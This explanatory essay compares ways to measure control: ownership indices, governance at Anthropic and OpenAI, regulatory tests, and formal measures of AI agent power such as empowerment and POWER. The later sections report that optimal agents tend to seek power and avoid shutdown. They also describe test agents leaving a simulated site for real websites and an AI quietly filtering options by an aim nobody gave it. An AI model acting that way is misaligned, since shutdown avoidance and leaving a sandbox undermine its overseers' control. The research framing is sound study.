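Three-quarters of the core were financial firms, many of which hold shares for other people. Some economists argue that such firms don't invest to control companies. Vitali and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do, but claim only that the largest holders could exert considerable control, by voting or negotiating informally. No study had shown that the core ever acted as a bloc. If its members vote independently, adding up their control exaggerates what any of them can do.

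Index funds make the question harder. An index fund buys shares in the companies on a list such as the S&P 500, so its manager can't easily threaten to sell one it dislikes. The manager influences companies mainly through voting and private talks, but a manager with stakes in thousands of companies gains little from studying each one. Mizuno and colleagues cite a finding that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were together the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies in 2015. Their stakes rarely exceeded 10%.

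How powerful such a stake looks depends almost entirely on the measure used. Suppose a manager holds 10% of a company and 360 others hold 0.25% each. If the others all vote by coin toss, the manager decides the outcome about 96% of the time. Its normalised Banzhaf index is only about 37%, because the small holders together also have many chances to cast a deciding vote. Its Shapley-Shubik index is about 11%, and the 50% rule gives it no control.

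The 50% rule also examines each stake separately. An investor might own 30% of a developer directly, plus most of a holding company that owns another 25%. It would command 55% of the votes, but its network control over the developer would be zero. Mizuno and colleagues correct this with a *Network Power Index*, which they calculate by simulation:

1. For each company, a program draws shareholders at random and adds up their votes until the total passes 50%.
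2. The last shareholder drawn controls the company for that round.
3. In the next round, that shareholder also votes the shares that the company owns in other companies.
4. After thousands of rounds, a shareholder's score for a company is the fraction of rounds in which it had control.

Suppose Investor 1 owns 40% of a developer, Investor 2 owns 30%, and a holding company owns 30%. Investors 2 and 3 each own half of the holding company. Half the time, Investor 2 controls the holding company, which gives it 60% of the developer's votes. The rest of the time, it has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. Investor 2's score is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3. Investor 1 has the largest direct stake but scores only 1/6.

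The index produced a very different ranking from the older measures when applied to 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders in 2016. The first column of ranks below uses the Shapley-Shubik index on direct stakes alone. All three rankings weight companies by revenue.

| Shareholder | Direct stakes | Network control | Network Power Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | 1st | 882nd | 31,340th |
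| Vanguard Group | 2nd | 96,635th | 360,167th |
| State Street | 5th | 485th | 3,297,262nd |
| Government of China | 272nd | 1st | 1st |

The Chinese government scores high on both network measures because it controls companies that themselves own large companies. BlackRock drops because the Network Power Index passes its power up to its own shareholders, such as the bank PNC, which owned 21% of it at the time. This doesn't mean PNC told BlackRock how to vote. The simulation gives one shareholder full control of each company in every round, so a fund manager's own executives never have full control. Mizuno and colleagues say that their index measures potential control and can't show whether managers such as Vanguard act independently of their owners.

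The Network Power Index also extends the Shapley-Shubik index, which performed badly in Leech's test. The ranking by direct stakes is more informative about who casts a fund's votes, while the Network Power Index is better for finding distant owners, such as governments, that might be able to take control.

### Anthropic's shares

Databases of ownership are little help with Anthropic, whose charter separates votes from money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

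- *Class A* shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- *Class N* shares have the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them. Strategic partners hold most of them.
- *Class T* is a single share belonging to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake. It elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- *Class F* is a single share belonging to a company that the seven co-founders own. It has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
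- *Class E* shares let employees vote on a few limited matters.

A measure based on percentage ownership would score the Class T and Class F shares at zero, because they carry no claim on profits. It would count Amazon and Google as significant owners, although their Class N shares normally carry no vote. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, those shares are worth roughly a tenth of the company, but the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they have all of the power over an ordinary resolution if they agree.

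Investors who bought Class A shares in Anthropic's initial public offering "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion of these shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion.

The Banzhaf scores depend on the decision:

| Decision | Founders' company | Trust | Class A holders as a group |
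|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing most of the directors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing the other directors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary shareholder resolutions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same resolutions if the founders deadlock | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row reflects a fallback rule. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A majority wins. When all seven founders vote yes or no, at least four agree, so a deadlock requires an abstention or a departure. If six founders voted at random, with yes and no equally likely, they would split three–three 31% of the time. The Class F share disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days.

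Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because they concern different matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar point about adding the trust's and the founders' powers as if they were percentages of one vote. A different quota would also need a new calculation. If a resolution required two-thirds of the votes, the founders' company could still block it, but would need about a third of the Class A votes to pass it.

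### Inside the boardroom

The trust chooses most of the directors, but the directors vote on the company's business themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026, before the public offering. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, common shareholders two, and investors with preferred shares one, but one of the trust's seats was vacant. The chief executive decided tied votes.

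With all seven seats filled, each director would be decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the others could vote, or 31%. The vacancy left six directors and made ties possible, which in effect gave the chief executive a second vote. This doubled the chief executive's chance of being decisive to 62.5% and cut every other director's to 25%.

Alliances would have made the difference larger. If the two founders on the board, the chief executive and the president, always voted together, they could lose only when all four other directors opposed them. The three directors the trust had elected could not outvote the other three, because the chief executive would break the tie. The trust had therefore lost its majority because one seat was empty, although it could regain the majority by filling that seat.

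Separate rules governed abolishing the trust's power. Under the charter at that time, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders, so the trust and each of those classes had a veto. The trust's own agreement was not public, but loops presumed that it also let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, the trust's score of 1 for choosing most of the directors would last only as long as those shareholders allowed.

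### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit foundation would own about 26% of the new company but would appoint all its directors and be able to remove them at any time. Microsoft would own about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so the percentages will have changed.

The foundation's score for choosing directors is 1, even though it owned only about a quarter of the company and Vitali's 50% rule would give it no control. If shareholders voted on a question in proportion to those original stakes, the result would depend on how the holders of the 47% voted. If they voted as one bloc, any two of the three parties could win together, and each would have a third of the power, as in the company with holdings of 49%, 49% and 2%.

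These scores treat the foundation and the company's board as separate bodies. At first, though, almost the same people sat on both boards, so to dismiss the company's directors, most of the foundation's directors would have had to remove themselves from the company's board.

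## Inferring who decides from what happens

The right to choose a company's directors gives little control if the directors approve whatever the chief executive proposes. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. These terms correspond closely to nominal and de facto control. Aghion and Tirole explain how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority, even when everyone follows the rules.

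### How the better-informed party ends up deciding

Suppose a board has formal authority over a chief executive, and the two must choose among three or more projects that look identical until someone investigates. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the chief executive does with probability e. If the board knows, it picks its favourite. If only the chief executive knows, he recommends his own favourite and the board accepts it, because some of the alternatives are very bad and the board can't tell which. If neither knows, they choose no project. The chief executive therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − E)e.

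The expected payoffs of the board (P) and the chief executive (A) are:

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

B is what the board gains from its favourite project, and b is what the chief executive gains from his. The board can expect a fraction α of B from the chief executive's favourite, and the chief executive can expect a fraction β of b from the board's. The last terms are the costs of investigating.

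If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the board decides 20% of the time, the chief executive decides 72% of the time, and 8% of the time nothing happens. With α at 0.7, the board expects 0.2B + 0.72 × 0.7B, or about 0.70B, before its costs. If it acted only on what it had found out for itself, it would get 0.2B. It therefore makes sense for the board to approve proposals it doesn't understand, as long as the two sides' aims are similar enough.

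Closer supervision also reduces the chief executive's reward for becoming better informed. That reward is proportional to (1 − E)b, so raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves it, and he will probably investigate less. Aghion and Tirole add that real authority moves down the hierarchy when superiors are overloaded, when deadlines are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they intervene.

Directors of an AI developer often depend on a few researchers to tell them whether a model is safe to release. If AI systems run the tests and write up the results, even those researchers may know less than they did. With E at 0.05 and e at 0.95, whoever controls the AI systems would decide about 90% of the time. But directors could use AI to check proposals themselves, which would raise E. Who decides therefore depends on who has the tools and whose aims the tools follow. If an AI system filtered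 the options according to an aim that nobody gave it, and nobody could check its work, the system itself would have real authority.

Nobody can observe E directly, but an analyst can record how long directors had the papers, whether they ordered their own tests, and how often they changed a recommendation. Even so, a board that approves 98 of 100 proposals may be ignorant, may be well informed and agree with them, or may be so strict that the chief executive proposes only what it will accept.

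### Three kinds of evidence

One way to infer who has de facto control is to look at who prevails in disputed decisions, as Dahl did in New Haven. This works best when disputes are frequent and similar, because a success rate counts every dispute equally. A chief executive who wins nine arguments about budgets but loses a tenth about whether to keep his job has a 90% success rate, even though the one loss removed him from his position.

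Another method is to ask who could block a decision or replace the person making it. This identifies powers nobody has used yet, but it overrates rights whose holders would lose too much by using them. An analyst who works from charters and contracts will also miss threats that appear in neither, such as a mass resignation.

*Process tracing* reconstructs a decision by establishing who proposed it, what each person knew, and what happened just before anyone changed their mind. If an investor forced a board to back down, the investor's pressure should come before the board's change of position. If the directors had already changed their minds before the investor called, the call is a weaker explanation. The method needs private documents and honest witnesses, and important conversations may leave no record.

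All three can fail when people give way in advance. Suppose ten AI suppliers negotiate with a ministry. Four ask for limits on how it uses their models, and the ministry gets its way with two of them. It then punishes one of the suppliers that held out. The next year, none of the ten asks for limits. The ministry now gets its way with all ten suppliers instead of eight, but there are no disputes to count. Its legal powers are the same as before, and the correspondence contains no argument because the suppliers' lawyers deleted the clause limiting use before sending their drafts.

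The suppliers' demands of other customers would be better evidence. If the suppliers still demand the same limits from hospitals and banks, fear of the ministry is a likely explanation, although the ministry may just be a more valuable customer.

### Legal tests of control

British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence, de facto control and full legal control. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority says that de facto control requires the ability to determine a company's commercial policy, while material influence requires only the ability to affect it, for example by vetoing proposals. A company can move up a level without buying shares, and the law firm Macfarlanes explains that such a move can count as a merger.

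Under EU merger law, control means being able to exercise *decisive influence*. A veto over the budget, business plan or senior appointments can be enough, so someone can have control under the EU test but only material influence under the British one. A minority shareholder can also have decisive influence if others rarely vote. If holders of only 70% of the shares vote, someone with 40% casts 57% of the votes.

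The accounting standard IFRS 10 defines control for a different purpose, to decide whose accounts should include a company. An investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, is exposed to those returns, and can use its power to change them. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 48% of the votes has control because thousands of other shareholders hold the rest and none has more than 1%.

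| Test | Veto over the budget | Being the only supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence (UK) | Usually enough | Can be enough |
| De facto control (UK) | Not enough alone | Enough only if the supplier can dictate policy |
| Decisive influence (EU) | Usually enough | Rarely enough without other links, such as shares |
| Control (IFRS 10) | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |

A cloud company that supplies all of a developer's compute could have material influence over it under British law but no control under IFRS 10. Analysts who rely on company accounts to identify control will miss much of the dependence that a removal test would reveal.

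### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the deadline for reviewing its acquisition of that influence had passed. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It examined three possible sources of control.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but it couldn't appoint a director and its votes mostly covered standard investor protections. Internal documents showed that it still used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. It also obtained a line of credit from a group of banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

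Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through compute, since it had been OpenAI's only supplier. In January 2025 the companies relaxed this arrangement. Microsoft kept the first right to supply new capacity, but OpenAI could buy elsewhere if Microsoft didn't meet its needs. Models that other businesses used through OpenAI's API still had to run on Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. Microsoft cited OpenAI's later partnership with Apple as evidence of OpenAI's independence. That is weak evidence, because the CMA found that Microsoft seemed content with the deal. OpenAI's search for other investors and compute suppliers is better evidence, because it didn't match Microsoft's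 interests.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy. This finding was about whether Microsoft's control met a threshold on a particular date. The CMA gave weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft's compute, under terms the companies had agreed only six weeks earlier. It linked the new terms to OpenAI's demand for compute, but a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could loosen a contract to do so.

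The inquiry also shows a weakness of asking companies who controls them. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024, it described levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using them. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring, and it argued that Microsoft had an incentive to use its rights over the plan to gain influence. OpenAI therefore had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power, and it may earlier have had a reason to play it down.

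The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure for economic growth had affected the result. The one-day inquiry is poor evidence for their suspicion, since the CMA had been collecting documents since December 2023.

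### Four days at OpenAI

The CMA had begun its investigation because of the events of November 2023. On the 17th, the six-member board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, as directors. Microsoft had less than an hour's warning of the announcement. On the 19th, Microsoft said it had hired Altman. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On the 21st, Microsoft publicly promised a job to any who wanted one. That evening, OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace much of the board.

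Counting who won each dispute gives opposite results depending on when the count stops. The board won on the first day, when it dismissed the chief executive, but by the fifth day he and the staff had prevailed. The board had the right to dismiss him throughout, but it risked losing most of the company's staff.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out this kind of pressure. It has no option for subordinates to quit, because they always do at least as well under the superior's decision as they would if nothing happened. OpenAI's staff had a better alternative, and Microsoft had made it more attractive.

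Tracing the process helps separate Microsoft's part from the staff's. The CMA found that Microsoft's executives had very little direct contact with the board, and that OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft's views weren't decisive. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it called Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of events.

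That summary is reasonable but hard to turn into numbers. Suppose Altman's chance of returning was 90% with both the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer, 20% with only one of them, and 10% with neither. Removing either one would cut the chance by 70 percentage points, for an apparent total of 140, but removing both would cut it by only 80. Averaging each party's effect over the possible orders in which the two might have acted, as the Shapley-Shubik index does, gives each 40 points. The data can't show that this division is fairer than any other, because the threat and the offer depended on each other.

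The staff had power because they were hard to replace. Stead and Hobbs warn that automation could reduce the leverage people get from the value of their labour. If AI could do most of a developer's research, a similar petition would worry its board much less. That could strengthen either the board or the chief executive, depending on who controlled the AI.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

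A government was central to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since 2025), whereas none took a visible part in Altman's return. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began when the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

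On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

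If the disputed decision is the contract term, neither side prevailed, because the department didn't get Claude on its terms and Anthropic lost the customer. The department's threat did not produce the response it wanted, so Dahl's measure would give the department little or no power over that term. It had much more power to harm Anthropic and, like the sentry who shot the saboteur, could punish without obtaining compliance. Counting only the open dispute also leaves out the restrictions Anthropic had already given up in the negotiations.

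The president's control over the agencies is easier to see. Two of them cut off access to Claude on the day of his order, and many more did so within a week. In August the district court held that the order was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The agencies had already obeyed it, an example of de facto control without a valid legal right. But the control had limits. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

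Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The district court found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. An under secretary claimed that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions.

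Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a second court's 2–1 ruling in September, which upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different law. The majority noted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't use old versions forever. The two courts' findings about Anthropic's technical power are compatible, because Anthropic had no control over the model already in use but did control what the next one would be like. An analyst who asks who could block a decision should therefore specify the period.

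The two courts disagreed more sharply about motive. The district court concluded that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. Its evidence included an email in which the under secretary told Anthropic's chief executive, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The appeals court majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential term, regardless of its views on regulation. The courts were reviewing separate actions under separate laws, but they drew on many of the same events. Process tracing can establish the order of events without settling what caused them.

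Thayer (2026), a supporter of the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. That is a reason to want the government to have control, but it doesn't establish how much control Anthropic had.

The ruling's largest effect may be on companies that never go to court. The dissenting judge warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. They may have agreed with him, wanted the business more, or expected to lose. After Anthropic's exclusion, the reason for their silence is even harder to infer. But the label may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed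 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it probably will.

The dispute reveals much less about who has control inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, negotiated for the company and announced its refusal. His board and investors may have agreed with him or been unable to stop him. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A brief puts less pressure on a government than the threat to resign had put on OpenAI's board.

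### Influence over public policy

Companies also try to change the law, and lobbying spending is the easiest measure of that effort, but it can overstate or understate a company's influence. A company may spend heavily because it expects to lose, or spend nothing because officials already agree with it. American lobbying disclosures also generally leave out advertising to the public and grants to research organisations.

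*Preference attainment* measures results instead, by comparing the final law with what the company asked for. One version calculates how much of the distance between the draft and the company's request the final law has covered:

attainment = 1 − |final − request| ÷ |draft − request|

Suppose a draft law gives AI developers 3 days to report a serious incident. Three companies ask for more time, and the final law allows 15 days.

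| Company | Lobbying spending | Request | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 30 days | 44% |
| B | $1 million | 15 days | 100% |
| C | Nothing | 20 days | 71% |

All three companies gained the same 12 extra days, and their scores differ only because their requests did. A scores lowest even though it spent the most. If A had asked for 60 days as a bargaining tactic, it would have scored 21%. A company that can guess the outcome could ask for exactly that and score 100%, like Dahl's chameleon in the Senate.

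Unlike Dahl's measure, the scores also don't account for what would have happened without the lobbying. A's attainment is 44% even if legislators had already settled on 15 days because another state used that figure, in which case A caused none of the change. A would get the same score if the deadline would have stayed at 3 days without its campaign, which would mean that A caused the whole change.

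Combining the two measures doesn't solve the problem, because companies choose which issues to spend on, and legislators might favour large employers whether or not they lobby. A law also has many provisions, and a company could win on ten minor ones but lose on the one that matters. The analyst therefore has to decide how much each provision counts.

Process tracing can narrow the possibilities. If a late amendment copies a company's suggested wording, the company probably supplied the text, although the legislator may have wanted the change anyway. A sudden loss of access allows a better comparison. Suppose the legislator closest to a company falls ill and a colleague with similar views takes over the bill. If the company's requests then start to fail while similar companies' requests keep succeeding, its access probably mattered. Such cases are rare, and they measure the value of only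 one relationship, which may be a small part of the company's influence.

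## Mathematical measures of an AI agent's power

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions instead of only answering questions, is easier to study than a company's political access. To learn what access to a legislator is worth to a company, a researcher may have to wait for the legislator to fall ill. With an AI agent, researchers can repeat the same situation many times and change one thing at a time. If the situation is simple enough, they can calculate the agent's power without running it.

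The calculation needs a model of the agent's world. *States* are the conditions that world can be in, *actions* are the agent's choices in each state, and *transitions* give the probability that an action in one state leads to another.

Suppose an agent can give a machine one command, which fixes the machine's mode for good. The agent could be in any of four positions:

- *Locked out*: the machine stays off whatever the agent does.
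- *Two modes*: the agent can choose either of two modes, and its commands always work.
- *Eight modes*: the same, but with eight modes to choose from.
- *Faulty*: the agent can choose among eight modes, but half of all commands crash the machine permanently instead.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005 to measure how much an agent can affect what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it with a formula from information theory:

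E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is the agent's action and S is what it perceives afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The difference is the amount of information the action gives about S. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions, so it measures the influence the agent could have, whatever it actually does.

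If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. The locked-out agent has 0 bits, an agent that can choose between two modes has 1 bit, and one that can choose among eight has 3 bits. In the faulty position, each of the eight commands has a 50% chance of ending in the same crash, which carries no information about the command, so empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1.5 bits.

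Empowerment can also cover several steps. An agent that can step in four directions or stand still on an open grid has 25 two-step sequences, but these end on only 13 different squares. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. At the closed end of a corridor, it could reach only three squares, so its two-step empowerment would be 1.6 bits.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they write the name of their measure in capitals. A goal in their model is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The POWER of state s is:

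POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could expect from s onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent with two lasting options picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With eight options, the average is 8/9. In the faulty position, the agent gets its favourite mode half the time and crashes the other half. The crash state's reward averages 1/2, so the agent's POWER is (1/2 × 8/9) + (1/2 × 1/2), or about 0.69.

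A score of 1/2 seems high for an agent with no control. It gets this score because even a helpless agent may happen to like its situation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a measure of power should reflect an agent's ability to steer outcomes, not its luck. In this example, subtracting 1/2 from every score would remove the contribution of luck.

Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown. But a high score doesn't predict where an agent will go. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The move towards less POWER is better for two-thirds of random goals, because the other move is a detour.

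Turner and colleagues object to empowerment for two reasons. It requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to measure, and in one of their examples the score alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. It can also miss how an early choice limits later ones. Suppose an agent runs one of two jobs in the morning and one of two others in the afternoon. If the morning choice settles the afternoon one, the agent has two possible schedules; otherwise it has four. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases at either time of day, because the formula counts only final states. With random rewards for each job, the best total for the day averages 1.33 when the agent can choose each job freely and about 1.23 when it can't, so a measure based on value captures the difference. Empowerment would capture it too if it counted whole histories instead of final states, as Turner and colleagues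 suggest.

### Goal attainment

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of how many goals someone can attain and how reliably. They wanted AI systems to use it to protect the power of the people around them, but the same formula can score an AI agent:

I = log₂ [C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + …]

C(g) is the probability that someone who pursues goal g attains it, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals that can be attained reliably count for more. If delay and any goals already met are ignored, eight goals that are certain to be attained give a score of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If each is attained half the time and ζ is 2, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, and the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

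Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from seven axioms. The first four require the score to:

- ignore the goals' names;
- rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable;
- rank two positions without regard to a goal that is equally attainable in both;
- stay the same if someone adds an impossible goal to the list.

Together, the first four axioms require the score to depend on a sum with one term per goal. The fifth requires a position with a good chance of achieving a few goals to score higher than one with a poor chance of achieving many, so each term must grow faster than the probability of achieving its goal. The sixth requires that delaying every goal equally not change which of two positions ranks higher, so each term must be a power of that probability. The last requires the scores of two unrelated situations to add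 up, so the score must use the logarithm of the sum.

The axioms don't fix the exponent. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With eight goals, for example, full control scores 3 bits, and pure chance, where each outcome has a probability of 1/8 whatever anyone does, scores −3 bits. The choice of exponent greatly affects the scores of unreliable agents. The faulty position would score 2 bits with an exponent of 1 and 0 bits with an exponent of 3.

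| Position | Empowerment | POWER | Goal attainment (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked out | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Two modes | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Eight modes | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| Faulty | 1.5 bits | 0.69 | 1 bit |

The goal-attainment column counts each mode and the machine being off as possible goals, but it does not count a crash as one. All three measures rank the reliable positions in the same order but place the faulty one differently. If the faulty agent's commands worked only 40% of the time, its empowerment would be 1.2 bits, still higher than that of the agent with two reliable modes, but its POWER (0.66) and goal-attainment score (0.36 bits) would be lower.

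The gap between empowerment and the ability to attain goals can be much wider when an agent controls many things that don't matter. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that can set up a person's controls in two ways. The first gives the person seven working switches unrelated to their four goals, and blocks those goals. The person's empowerment over three steps is 9 bits, though they can attain none of their goals. The second freezes the switches and lets the person attain any of the four goals with certainty, but their empowerment is only 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first setup.

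Even without such traps, the two measures are not interchangeable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a possible goal. The rankings by empowerment and by goal attainment had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Agents and people who make mistakes

Empowerment and POWER both measure what an agent could do if it always chose perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this standard, anyone has the power to win the lottery, because they could pick the winning ticket. They suggest calculating POWER from the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent could reach five lasting outcomes, but reaching two of them requires finding particular actions among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards as before, an agent that acts blindly scores 1/2, one that has found three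 of the outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6. The agent's position is the same in all three cases, so a measure that ignores what the agent knows can be badly wrong.

Heitzig and Potham include such limits from the start. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is eight times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With an exponent of 2, the person's goal-attainment score peaks at about 1.2 bits with seven options. With 50 options, the person usually chooses wrongly, and the score falls to just below zero. Empowerment doesn't account for these mistakes, so it rises to 5.6 bits.

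They also model other people's behaviour, because most goals depend on it. A driver can cross a junction safely only if the others stop at their red light, so a model that left out this habit would understate what the driver can do. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, people assume that an AI system will take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage AI systems to make promises, not because people are that pessimistic, so it would be poorly suited to simply measuring someone's power.

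An AI agent's power depends partly on how operators, customers and other agents would respond to its actions. For example, an agent that can email every customer has little power if a manager would stop the messages.

### Estimates from an agent's logs

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate agents' influence from logs of what the agents read and did, because nobody can list every state of an environment like the internet. They train a program to recognise which later observation followed from a given moment in a log, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. The more that knowing the action helps the program, the more influence the action had.

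In tests of four language models on four simulated websites, higher empowerment went with better task performance on three of the sites, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks required reasoning about prices more than finding pages. Across all four sites together, the correlation was only 0.39.

The method also picked out an important event that no one had labelled. In a version of the site where agents had to find a username and password, typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. A true average of this kind can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects error in the approximation.

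Some high scores had little to do with useful control, as with the seven switches. One model scored well on a copy of Reddit partly because it left the copy for real websites in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

A powerful agent can also get a low score if its behaviour is predictable. Song and colleagues base the score on the actions an agent takes, not on the mix of actions that would score highest. If an agent deleted a company's database every time it found one, those deletions would add nothing to its score, because anyone who knew the situation could already predict the action.

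Other tests have also used very small environments. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a small grid to increase a person's power. In all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way, although no one had told it where the person wanted to go. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026, in *Active Inference*) used empowerment to distinguish systems with different degrees of agency in a maze with three actions.

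### Whose goals, and how finely described

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives an example in which the better of two positions depends on the agent's goals, so no single score can rank them correctly for agents with different goals. There are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid a single disaster should choose the first position, where it is certain to succeed, over the second, where its chance is about 92%. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%.

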